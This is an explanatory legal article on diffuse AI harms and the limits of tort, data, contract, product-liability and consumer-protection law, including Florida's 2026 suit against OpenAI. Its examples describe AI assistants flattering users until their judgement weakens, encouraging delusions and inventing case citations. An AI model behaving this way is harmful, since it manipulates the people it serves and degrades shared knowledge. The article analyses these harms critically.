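# Diffuse harms from AI that no protected legal interest covers

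## What a protected legal interest is and how a harm can lack one

Diffuse harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are losses spread so thinly or so widely that nobody can identify a particular victim. AI may weaken a society's shared knowledge and people's skills, slowly change what people believe and want, and leave them with less say over their society's direction. All of this can happen without injuring anyone in a way that a court would recognise. When a driverless car hits a cyclist, there is an injured person, a medical bill and a company to sue, but there may be none of these when a population becomes slightly worse at telling true from false.

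Tort law, which lets one person claim compensation from another for a wrong other than a breach of contract, does not cover every loss. If a new bakery takes half the customers of an older one across the street, the older bakery loses a great deal of money, but the new one does not have to compensate it. A claim succeeds only if the defendant has injured a protected interest, meaning something the law protects from harm by others, such as bodily health, property, reputation or privacy.

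### Two ways of drawing up the list

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, in the English translation available from the Federal Ministry of Justice, imposes liability on anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another person's "life, limb, health, freedom, property or some other right". The list does not include money as such. German lawyers generally read "freedom" narrowly, as freedom of bodily movement. Judges can recognize further rights under "some other right", but the phrase does not cover every other interest.

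A dispute over a power cut shows how strictly German judges apply the list. In 1973 a building firm negligently damaged an electric cable while digging, and a manufacturer lost power for 27 minutes. The manufacturer sued, putting its lost production at 1,157 marks. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1976) rejected the claim. The power cut had damaged none of the manufacturer's property. The judges also refused to treat the running of the business as the injured right, because a power cut affects everyone, including many people who lose money but run no business and so would have no claim. They conceded that the line between physical damage and financial loss was somewhat surprising (a leading scholar had called it "crude"), but they kept to it because the legislature had decided against a general liability for purely economic loss.

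The code has other routes to compensation. Section 826 covers anyone who intentionally inflicts damage in a manner offending common decency. It does not list protected interests, but the requirement of intent keeps it narrow. Section 823(2) covers breach of a statute that is meant to protect another person. The manufacturer also relied on this provision, because local building regulations required builders to protect supply lines. This claim failed too, because the BGH found no sign that the regulations were meant to benefit individual electricity users. Anyone suing under section 823(2) over a breach of AI regulation would likewise have to show that the legislature meant the rule to protect them.

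Judges can also broaden an interest already on the list. In a judgment translated for the German Law Archive, a higher court rejected as too narrow a lower court's view that destroying a man's frozen sperm was not a physical injury. The higher court interpreted "physical injury" broadly and treated the right to one's own body as part of a general right of personality.

Common-law countries such as England and the United States have no single list of protected interests. Their judges developed separate torts case by case, each protecting its own interest. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Tort Law* covers physical harm to the person, mental suffering (especially when it follows a physical injury), reputation and privacy. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers that sets out American case law in the form of a code, also has chapters on misrepresentation that causes financial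 loss, injurious falsehood and wrongful prosecution. France goes further and leaves the limits of protection to its courts. *The scope of protection by tort law, liberal rights, pure economic loss* (2022) describes a trade-off in which the French approach is more flexible and the German one makes outcomes easier to predict.

Several common-law torts deal with false statements, but they don't directly cover much of what people fear from AI. Defamation protects the person a falsehood is about, and misrepresentation protects a person who lost money by relying on one. No tort on these lists protects the public's ability to find out what is true.

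### Harm without a listed interest

Identifying harms that fall outside the lists requires a definition of "harm" that does not depend on them. Much of this debate starts from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he writes that people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out, and that to harm them is to invade that interest. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) takes her definition of harm for AI from Feinberg's later book (1984), which defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest.

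By that definition, the manufacturer in the power cut did suffer a harm, because somebody's carelessness set back its interest in production. But the law did not protect that interest. People have many more interests than legislators and judges have chosen to protect, and a harm that affects only the others will lack a protected interest. The definition also requires the setback to be wrongful. The old bakery's rival did nothing wrong, so the bakery's setback was not a harm.

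Feinberg divides interests into two sorts. Welfare interests are in things anybody needs whatever their aims, such as health and enough money, and people have these interests whether or not they want those things. Ulterior interests are in long-range goals, such as producing a book or raising a family. They exist only because the person wants the goal, so they change when the person's wants change. Feinberg draws the uncomfortable conclusion that corrupting someone's character harms that person only if they already had a stake in being good. Similarly, if a machine slowly alters what its users want, they may end up with no interest that the change has set back. Most people do seem to have a stake, beforehand, in forming their own wants, but few could put it into words, and section 823(1) does not mention it.

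As Kernohan (1995) explains in *Rights against Polluters*, Feinberg also used the term "accumulative harm" for harm that many people's actions cause together when no single person's action would be enough to cause it. In the standard case, no one car emits enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but the exhaust of many cars can build up to an unhealthy level. Kernohan argues that the leading philosophical theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from public accumulative harms like this one, and concludes that pollution rules should aim to prevent harm to interests instead of protecting rights. Rights fit such harms poorly because a right is a claim against somebody, and each driver can truthfully say that the air would be just as bad without them.

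Accumulative harm concerns how many people cause a harm, while Smuha sorts harms by who suffers them. Her running example is a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour who suffers discrimination because of the system suffers an individual harm, and the sum of these individual harms is a collective harm. Everyone, including people whose faces are never scanned, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Damage to that interest is a societal harm, which is a harm to an interest of society as a whole, over and above the sum of harms to individuals.

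Her example of voter manipulation shows why the third category needs separate treatment. A company profiles people and targets them with political messages. The law responds mainly by giving each person rights over their own data, which they can to some extent sign away by clicking "agree". That consent does nothing to protect everyone else affected by the election result.

Tan, a policy researcher who wrote about these categories for the London School of Economics in 2023, thinks the line between collective and societal harm needs more explanation. Tan proposes drawing society as a network in which dots represent people and lines represent the ties between them. Individual and collective harms damage the dots, while societal harms damage the lines and can do so even when neither person at the end of a line has suffered directly. This model fits political polarisation very well. It fits the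 loss of skills less well because a skill belongs to a person rather than a tie, although a society in which nobody can do a certain job has a problem that no individual in it has.

### Four harms from AI

*Epistemic degradation* is a decline in a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and maintain reliable shared knowledge. Suppose a woman wants to know whether the maternity ward in her town is going to close. She finds a dozen articles, most of them machine-written, with the same mistake copied from one to the next. Her neighbour asks an AI assistant and gets a different answer. When the hospital finally posts a correct notice, half the town does not believe it. The town has become less able to settle a question of fact, although nobody has libelled anyone or lost any money.

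*Gradual manipulation* is influence that changes what a person believes or wants over many interactions, in ways that bypass or weaken their own judgement. For example, a man tells an AI assistant every evening about a quarrel with his sister, and the assistant takes his side. No single reply contains a lie, but by spring he has stopped speaking to her and regards that as his own considered decision. Researchers call the assistant's behaviour sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests.

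*Deskilling* means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. It often begins with cognitive offloading, the handing over of a mental task to a tool, which is usually harmless, as when people use a calculator for long division. Suppose software writes the first draft of every contract at a law firm. The senior partner could once draft a contract from a blank page but now finds it hard, and the trainee never learned how. The partner is worse off than before, while the trainee has lost no ability she had and is worse off only than she would otherwise have been. Whether both have been harmed depends on the baseline, and *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) deals with both possible baselines, how a person was before and how she would otherwise have been.

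*Aggregate disempowerment* is a loss of human influence over society's direction through many separate decisions to rely on AI. Suppose a housing association lets a model rank applicants for its flats, a local bank uses one to rank loan applications, and the council uses one to rank planning objections. Each decision is sensible and saves money, and staff can overrule the model, though they seldom do. After ten years, most choices about who lives in the town and what gets built there run through systems that no resident voted for and few can question. The systems may also deal directly with one another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that interactions between AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps) can produce failures that no single organisation's controls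 can address, and no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks they examine.

### Four tests

A legal claim over any of these harms needs a protected interest, someone entitled to claim, a provable cause, and a remedy that would help. A harm can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other three.

The following case passes all of these tests. A chemical plant lets a solvent into a river, and a fish farmer downstream loses the stock in her private ponds. Under section 960 of the German Civil Code, wild animals are ownerless while they are free, but fish in private ponds are not, so the stock was her property. The harm has one source, and money can replace the fish.

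The loss could instead fall on a riverside hotel whose guests had booked for the angling and have cancelled. The hotelier is easy to identify, the plant clearly caused the loss, and money would compensate for it. But the solvent has damaged nothing that the hotelier owns. The lost bookings are a purely financial loss, like the lost production in the power cut, and the claim fails because no protected interest covers them.

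Or suppose that only wild fish died, in a stretch of open river where nobody holds fishing rights. A statute may well forbid the discharge, so the law does protect the water. The cause is clear, and an order to stop the discharge and restock the river would help. But nobody can bring a claim unless legislation allows an authority or an association to go to court.

If the farmer's fish do die, but because forty plants upstream each released an amount that would have been harmless alone, she has suffered what Feinberg calls an accumulative harm. Her claim fails on causation, because everyone can see how much damage the plants did together but no one can prove what any one of them did. *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2005) starts from this situation. Section 830 of the German Civil Code offers some help by making each of several people involved responsible when nobody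 can establish which of them caused the damage. That rule suits a case where one of the forty plants killed the fish, but it fits awkwardly where none of them did so alone.

In the final case, there is again only one plant, but the farmer's stock was a breed that existed nowhere else. She owned the stock, has a right to sue and can prove that the plant was responsible. The court can award her the market price and order the plant to stop, but neither remedy can bring back the breed.

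The river example separates the tests, but AI's diffuse harms tend to fail several at once. The woman asking about the maternity ward has no listed interest in an accurate answer, no better right to complain than anyone else in town, and no way of tracing the mistake to its origin. Smuha, who also uses pollution as an analogy, names three reasons why individuals are unlikely to bring such cases even where they could. They often cannot see what a system did to them, let alone prove it (the knowledge gap problem). Each person's loss is too small to justify the expense of a challenge (the threshold problem). And many have accepted the practice in return for some personal gain (the egocentrism problem). She also acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because the slow erosion of a democratic institution is harder to see and measure than an oil spill.

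### Harms that come from training

Some of these harms have an ordinary wrongdoer, such as a person who uses a model to flood a town with fake news about its hospital. The law has long experience with people who misuse tools. An alignment-relevant harm comes from what a model was trained to do or optimise, rather than from a malicious user. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

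The man with the sister is the clearest case. Suppose the developer trained the assistant partly on users' ratings of its replies, and users rated agreement highly, so the assistant learned to agree. Nobody intended to break up a family, and every evening the man got an answer he liked. The assistant also tends to agree with all its other users, so the effect is widespread and hard to notice in any one conversation.

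This changes who can be at fault in law. Feinberg held that only human beings, alone or in groups and organisations, can invade an interest, so an earthquake, however much damage it does, does not harm anyone in the usual legal sense. If a model's behaviour is to count as more than bad luck, then, somebody must have been at fault in how they built it, tested it or put it on the market. The same one of the four harms can also fall inside this category in some cases and outside it in others. Epistemic degradation, for example, can come from a propagandist or from a model that learned to sound confident. Deskilling is a borderline case, because a model that does the trainee's drafting well is doing what its makers intended. It is arguable whether they chose the wrong aim by training it to finish tasks when it might have taught her to do them, or simply made the product that people wanted.

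### Six views of what to do

People who accept this description of the problem disagree about what to do. Some lawyers think individual claims can expand to cover these harms, much as "physical injury" came to cover frozen sperm. Others would have public authorities sue on behalf of everyone, which removes the need to find a particular victim. A third group says the European Union's risk regulation already covers harms to society. Smuha and others want the law to recognise new interests, with environmental law as a model. Sceptics reply that much of this should stay outside the law, because people are free to change their minds and to give up skills they no longer want. Some would rely on developers, who can prevent these harms in training and design.

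## First view: individual claims can stretch to cover these harms

Lawyers who expect individual claims to cover AI's harms point to how negligence law grew. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed May Donoghue to sue a ginger beer manufacturer over a decomposed snail she said was in her bottle. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue on, and no statute gave her a claim. The judges held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care not to injure the people who use its products. English courts have since applied that principle to new trades and machines, usually without new legislation.

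The fullest account of how they might apply it to AI is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The Taskforce explains how English law applies to new technology. It is backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. The Statement covers unintended harm and concludes that courts can deal with AI by extending existing rules step by step, by analogy with earlier cases. It is not binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

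This claim is smaller than it may appear. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be. Most of the Statement is about who is liable for familiar kinds of loss when software contributed to them, such as a missed tumour, a bad trade or a libel. Donoghue also complained of a familiar kind of harm, a stomach illness, which the law already treated as an injury, and the judges extended the range of people who could be liable for it. Someone who has lost a skill, or some independence of mind, needs judges to extend the list of injuries as well.

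An invented example shows how far individual claims would have to stretch. A letting agent in Leeds pays £20 a month for a general-purpose chatbot. At first she uses it to word emails. Within a year she asks it which tenant to believe, whether to forgive a friend and what to think about a planned bypass, and it usually agrees with whatever she seems to want. After two years she finds it hard to make up her mind about anything without it, and her opinions change with how she phrases the question. Her doctor finds no illness, and she has kept her job and lost no money.

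### Carelessness in building a chatbot

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken, and that this caused her a foreseeable loss.

Whether a developer owes a duty depends largely on how specific its product is. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the Statement, the maker of a tool for reading medical scans may owe one if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee. In an example closer to the letting agent's, Vos (2026) says in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that he thinks app developers may well be liable if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without taking enough care over how the bots respond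 on subjects such as self-harm.

The letting agent's chatbot is a general product, but a company whose users ask for personal advice every day would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen that use. The Taskforce also thinks that a company is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already released updates to reduce a risk. A developer that has tried to make one version less flattering may therefore have strengthened a legal claim against it over the next version.

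She could also make a respectable argument that the developer was careless. *New statement on liability for AI harms*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the Taskforce, in discussing false statements by chatbots, suggests looking for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, not in the output itself. The same approach would suit harms that come from training. If the developer rewarded the model for pleasing users and never checked whether it agreed with them when they were wrong, a court could examine those choices without asking what the model "meant".

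People who never used the product would find it harder to bring a claim. A&O Shearman points out that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty owed to an indeterminate class. The residents of a town with unreliable information are such a class, and so are those of a town that relies on automated rankings.

### When a change in the mind counts as an injury

The letting agent would have difficulty showing damage that the courts recognise. Where there is no physical injury, English courts compensate negligently caused mental harm only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. In *Hinz v Berry* (1970), a woman saw a car crash into her family at the roadside, killing her husband. The Court of Appeal upheld an award for the depression she developed, but Lord Denning stressed that courts award no damages for grief or sorrow.

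Gradual manipulation can cross this threshold if it ends in illness, for example when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions until he needs treatment, but leaving a man estranged from his sister is not enough. The letting agent has become indecisive and suggestible, but no doctor has diagnosed this as an illness.

Judges have sometimes accepted less obvious injuries, though, and two of those decisions are this view's best support on deskilling. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), an educational psychologist had failed to detect a girl's dyslexia. The House of Lords decided in the girl's favour and accepted that a lower level of educational achievement could count as damage. In *Dryden v Johnson Matthey* (2018), workers making catalytic converters had become sensitised to platinum salts. They had no symptoms and would stay well if they avoided platinum, but they could no longer do the same work.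 The Supreme Court treated this as a personal injury because the physical change had reduced their capacity for work.

A trainee lawyer who never learned to draft a contract is somewhat like the girl in *Phelps*, and a partner who has forgotten how is somewhat like the platinum workers, but neither comparison is secure. The psychologist in *Phelps* had assessed the girl herself, whereas the developer of a drafting tool has normally taken on no responsibility for anyone's education. The platinum workers had a bodily change that a medical test could detect, and a lawyer who is out of practice would have to persuade a court that losing a skill is the same kind of change.

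An earlier decision, *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating* (2007), supports the opposite conclusion. Asbestos had left a group of men with thickened patches on the membrane around their lungs. The House of Lords rejected their claims because the patches caused no symptoms and the men were not appreciably worse off. Their anxiety about future disease was not grounds for a claim either.

The letting agent is closer to these men than to the platinum workers. She may well have changed, but she earns what she earned before and copes as long as she has the chatbot. She would have a better argument if the service closed and she then failed at her job, because the damage from this kind of dependence is hardest to show while the product still works.

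Even if a court accepted that she had suffered damage, it might reduce her award because she had helped to cause that damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and avoidable. The developer would no doubt argue that she ignored its warnings. A&O Shearman reports that this defence is more likely to arise in commercial disputes, so it might not reduce her award much.

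### Lost money

English law, like German law in the power-cut case, is reluctant to compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, which describes the January 2026 draft, explains that recovery requires a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. The most relevant example is negligent misstatement, where someone who loses money by reasonably relying on careless information can sometimes recover the loss from whoever supplied it.

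When a statement comes from a chatbot, the court first has to decide who legally made it. The chatbot cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. The Taskforce thinks a business is likely to be responsible if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf, and a Canadian tribunal has held an airline liable for what the chatbot on its website told a customer. The developer of the underlying model is less likely to be liable because it probably makes no statement to the user in the legal sense. A company that merely passes on text labelled as AI-generated probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

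Suppose the hospital's own chatbot wrongly told the woman in the maternity ward example that the ward had closed, and she paid for a bed at a private clinic. She might recover the fee, but her neighbours, who no longer know which notices to believe, have lost no money and have no claim. Misstatement claims can address little of epistemic degradation beyond losses like hers. The threat of such claims may make some businesses more careful, but it may also lead them to add disclaimers, which do not help a town agree on the facts.

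Negligence law affects deskilling mainly through claims for clients' losses. A client can sue a law firm over a bad AI-drafted contract, for example. The Taskforce thinks that professionals who fail to oversee AI output are likely to be negligent, which gives firms a reason to keep people who can still recognise a bad contract. But it also thinks that a professional could be liable for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have, and gives the example of a radiologist who does without a system that could have found a cancer. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who belonged to the Statement's expert group, expects the standard of care to rise as the tools improve and spread. Whittaker rightly presents this as ordinary professional law, but it also makes working without AI legally riskier as a profession comes to depend on it. Negligence law can therefore encourage deskilling,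 even though it penalises some of the results.

The letting agent has no use for any of this, because she has lost no money.

### Privacy and personal data

The English tort of misuse of private information protects information a person could reasonably expect to keep private, and courts weigh that protection against other people's freedom of expression. Data protection law covers nearly any information about an identifiable person. The Taskforce left data protection law out of the Statement, but it is one of the more promising routes because claimants can recover damages for distress without a psychiatric illness.

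Claimants must show some damage. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users over secret tracking. It held that losing control of one's data was not enough on its own under the statute then in force. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a breach of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not be serious.

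These rules could apply to a company that secretly profiled its users' moods to keep them talking. They offer less protection against a chatbot that flatters users, because it can do so using only what they choose to type. The letting agent supplied all her information herself, and the company used it to answer her. If the company also unlawfully trained a model on her conversations, she could claim for the distress this caused her, but the award would not cover her weakened judgement.

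Data protection law is more useful against aggregate disempowerment than the other candidates. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 could therefore cover the local bank in the earlier example, even though staff there can overrule the model's ranking. Supporters of the first view predict this sort of extension. It benefits individual borrowers, who can demand that a human look at their own applications. But a thousand of them could do so successfully without anyone considering whether the town should be run this way.

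### What the company promised

Contract is the most flexible of the candidates because it protects whatever the parties have promised each other, rather than a fixed list of interests. The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between the companies that build, supply and use AI.

English courts will even compensate disappointment if the promise was about something other than money. In *Farley v Skinner* (2001), a man buying a house asked his surveyor to check whether aircraft noise would affect it. The surveyor carelessly told him that it probably would not. The house was worth what he had paid, but the House of Lords still upheld an award of £10,000 for the discomfort. By the same reasoning, a company that sold an AI tutor with a promise to teach contract drafting might owe compensation to a trainee who never learned it. A company that promised its chatbot would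 leave users better able to think for themselves would also be liable if, through the company's carelessness, the chatbot left them less able to.

Few companies have a reason to promise that, and consumers cannot negotiate the terms of a mass-market chatbot. Legislation adds some promises to those terms. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose. The letting agent could argue that an adviser that agrees with everything is not fit for giving advice. This may be her best claim. If it succeeded, the usual remedy would be a repair or a price reduction, so she might get back part of her £20 a month.

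Contract law also gives little protection to anyone who is not a party to the contract. The applicants for the housing association's flats never signed the purchase agreement for its ranking model, and the neighbours in the maternity ward example have no contract with whoever generated the articles.

### Strict liability for products

Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. A manufacturer has to pay for certain kinds of harm if its product was defective, however hard it tried to make the product safe.

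In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The Taskforce thinks the Act generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a tangible product. On that reading, if a talking toy and a website ran the same model and gave a child the same dangerous advice, only the toy's manufacturer would face strict liability under the Act. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has said it will review how the law treats pure software, and planned to consult on proposals in the second half of 2026.

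The European Union has already abandoned this distinction. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a directive of 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* describes the main changes, several of which might have been written for opaque systems that act slowly:

- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
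- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, and the company then has to rebut the presumption.
- Claims for latent personal injury can come up to 25 years after the product went on the market.

The Directive also extends its coverage to medically recognised harm to psychological health and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes of customers whose AI agents lose their money. How much a claimant receives for pain and suffering still depends on national law.

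Some doubt remains about whether chatbots count as products. Drawing on work by the European Law Institute, Vos describes three ways an online service might count as a product or part of one, and predicts "legal difficulty and even confusion".

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Many states will miss it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of starting. Slovakia has since finished. At the end of November, Wolf Theiss still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. Germany's government has put a bill to rewrite its 1989 product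 liability statute before the Bundestag. The delays matter to claimants because a directive binds states, and a person generally cannot rely on it directly against a company until the state has written it into national law.

Suppose the letting agent lived in Bratislava and started using a newly released chatbot in 2027, with the same result two years later. She would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and she could ask the court to make it disclose its tests for sycophancy. But she would still lose unless she had suffered a medically recognised harm. The EU's legislators greatly widened the definition of a product but added only cautiously to the list of damage covered.

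A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would not have changed this. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, through disclosure and a presumption of causation, but it would have left national law to decide which kinds of damage count.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called again for AI liability rules in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that nobody would call a phone charger innovative if it exploded in their house. The comparison works well for a chatbot that makes someone ill. But an exploding charger harms people's health or property, which every list of protected interests includes, so the comparison is less helpful for harms outside those lists.

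### The case for leaving it to judges

A supporter of the first view can accept that the letting agent has almost no claim today and still oppose a new statute to help her. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* makes this argument in general terms, about the United States. People greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church at first praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later tried to restrain it, and novels, comic books and video games went through similar cycles.

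Dickinson thinks the laws written in such periods are usually bad. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, large companies have the most influence over the drafting, and the resulting rules are hard to update. A recent example is a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state, while the larger platforms could afford to comply. Judges, by contrast, decide disputes that have already happened, and they apply the same rules about fraud, injury and broken promises to everyone. Dickinson does not rule out changes to the law but wants them to be rare, modest and general.

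People have long worried that new media weaken judgement. A right to unimpaired judgement, if enacted in a hurry, might look as misguided in thirty years as the campaigns against comics do now.

Judges can extend the law only in cases that somebody brings, which weakens this argument. The claimants in *Phelps* and *Dryden* had lost earnings, which made their cases worth fighting. Smuha's threshold and knowledge gap problems apply to a slight, undiagnosed loss, so it will seldom reach a court. Courts will therefore develop the common law on AI mostly through cases about suicides, psychoses and large financial losses, and may never hear a case like the letting agent's. State attorneys general in America can sue without having been injured themselves, but those suits are not individual claims.

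Dickinson also writes that "harm is still harm", but that doesn't help when people disagree about whether something is a harm. The House of Lords had to answer that question about poor schooling in *Phelps*, where it was easier because a professional had taken on the task of assessing one particular child. If English judges extend the list of injuries to include lost abilities, the first successful claim is more likely to concern an AI tutor sold to a school than a general-purpose chatbot.

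## Second view: public authorities can sue on behalf of everyone

The letting agent's loss is too small for her to sue over, but millions of other people talk to the same few chatbots. A public authority suing on behalf of all of them would not have to find her, prove that she is ill or persuade her to risk her savings on legal fees. Supporters of this approach think it removes the main weakness of individual claims.

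Authorities have three main tools. Consumer-protection statutes let them act against companies that mislead or unfairly treat people. Public nuisance law lets them end an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. In Brazil they can also sue over diffuse interests, which belong to the public as a whole and cannot be divided among its members.

### Misleading and unfair practices

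Under Florida's consumer-protection statute, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state therefore does not have to identify anyone who was misled. A court can order the company to stop the practice and impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. The usual American test is whether it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by any benefit. In a 1980 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which comes close to describing a diffuse harm. But the statement excludes most emotional and subjective harm, and the letting agent's indecision might well count as subjective.

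Suppose the developer of the letting agent's chatbot advertised it as a source of honest advice, knowing that it tended to agree with everyone. A state would have a good case that this was deceptive. Suppose instead that a competitor sells an equally flattering chatbot and admits this on the first screen. The competitor has deceived nobody, and it can argue that its customers could have avoided any injury by choosing another product. Her judgement might weaken just as much with either chatbot. Consumer-protection law therefore deals much better with concealed harms than with harms that people accept knowingly, or half knowingly.

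The FTC came closest to addressing epistemic degradation in a case against Rytr, a writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. In 2024 the commission accused the company of unfairly supplying the means to fill the internet with fake reviews. The people at risk were readers of reviews, most of whom had never heard of Rytr. The company agreed to an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, cancelled the order, concluding that the original complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order burdened AI innovation. The readers had no say in either decision, which is a drawback of relying on an authority to sue on everyone's behalf.

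The FTC has since become more active again. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. A subpoena is a demand for information, so the subpoenas do not yet show which harms the commission would treat as unfair.

### Rights that belong to the public

Public nuisance began as an offence in medieval England, where a typical offender blocked a highway. The American Law Institute defines it as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, and explains that such a right is collective. Each person's right not to be defrauded or carelessly injured does not become a public right just because a wrongdoer violates it many times.

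The Institute illustrates this with a polluted stream. The pollution is a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a navigable stream and so takes away everyone's right to fish there, but not merely because it stops a hundred riverside owners from using the water. An American authority could therefore sue over wild fish that belonged to nobody, which no individual in the earlier river example could do.

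Smuha draws nearly the same line between collective and societal harm. If a million people each lose some skill at drafting contracts, that looks like a million separate losses. A town that can no longer establish whether its maternity ward is closing looks more like the river, because the residents share the loss. In theory, nuisance therefore fits epistemic degradation and aggregate disempowerment better than it fits deskilling.

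The remedy, abatement, is also promising. A court can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up. If a harm comes from how a company trained its model, an order to train it differently would help every user, including those who never noticed anything wrong.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Earlier in 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in the first state action over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida filed a much broader suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

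The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. The first four rely on the state's consumer-protection statute and allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and the collection of young children's data without their parents' consent. The fifth and sixth allege negligence and gross negligence. The seventh and eighth treat ChatGPT as a defective product, one because of its design and the other because it lacked proper warnings. The ninth alleges that OpenAI fraudulently misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, and the tenth alleges a public nuisance. Every count except the ninth also names Altman.

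Much of the complaint concerns suicides, killings, dangerous medical advice and Altman's conduct as a manager. But the state also alleges on the second page that "users have lost critical thinking skills", and later spends several pages on evidence for this. It relies mainly on an MIT Media Lab experiment that recorded brain activity, a survey of office workers by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, and a Brookings report on schoolchildren. It also cites research in which students who used ChatGPT reasoned less well than students who used a search engine. In those pages, the state doesn't name any Floridian who has lost the ability to think critically. It may not need to if it is suing on everyone's behalf, but it will still have to prove that the loss occurred.

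Florida describes this loss as "physiological" and compares it to the decline of ageing brains. This wording matters legally because every list of protected interests includes health, but none includes keeping a skill. By calling the loss "cognitive decline", the state can include it in the counts on gross negligence, defective design, missing warnings, misrepresentation and nuisance. But the description goes further than the evidence, since weaker brain activity in people writing with a chatbot's help may only mean that they are doing less of the work.

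Florida also cites evidence that AI gives unreliable information. In an international study, AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers, and a Florida appeal judge has seen a growing number of court filings that misuse AI. Some lawyers have cited cases that ChatGPT invented. A legal system depends on everyone being able to trust that cited cases exist, so this is an example of damage to shared knowledge. Yet Florida uses this evidence mainly to show that OpenAI's advertising was false. On that claim, the wronged party is the customer who expected a reliable product, rather than the public, whose courts have become less reliable.

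The nuisance count could have filled this gap, but Florida defines the public right as one to "public health, safety, and peace", and describes a nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. It does not claim a public right to reliable knowledge, independent judgement or human control over institutions. That was probably prudent, because judges are already familiar with public health, but it also means Florida could win on all ten counts without establishing any new interest.

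OpenAI tried to have the case heard in federal court. In July, the state was asking for it to be sent back to state court, as Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. A judge sent it back in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

Florida then asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the trial. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants to keep children off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. It also wants to restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. These last two requests are directly relevant to gradual manipulation, and would protect the letting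 agent, if she lived in Florida, without anyone having to decide whether she had suffered an injury.

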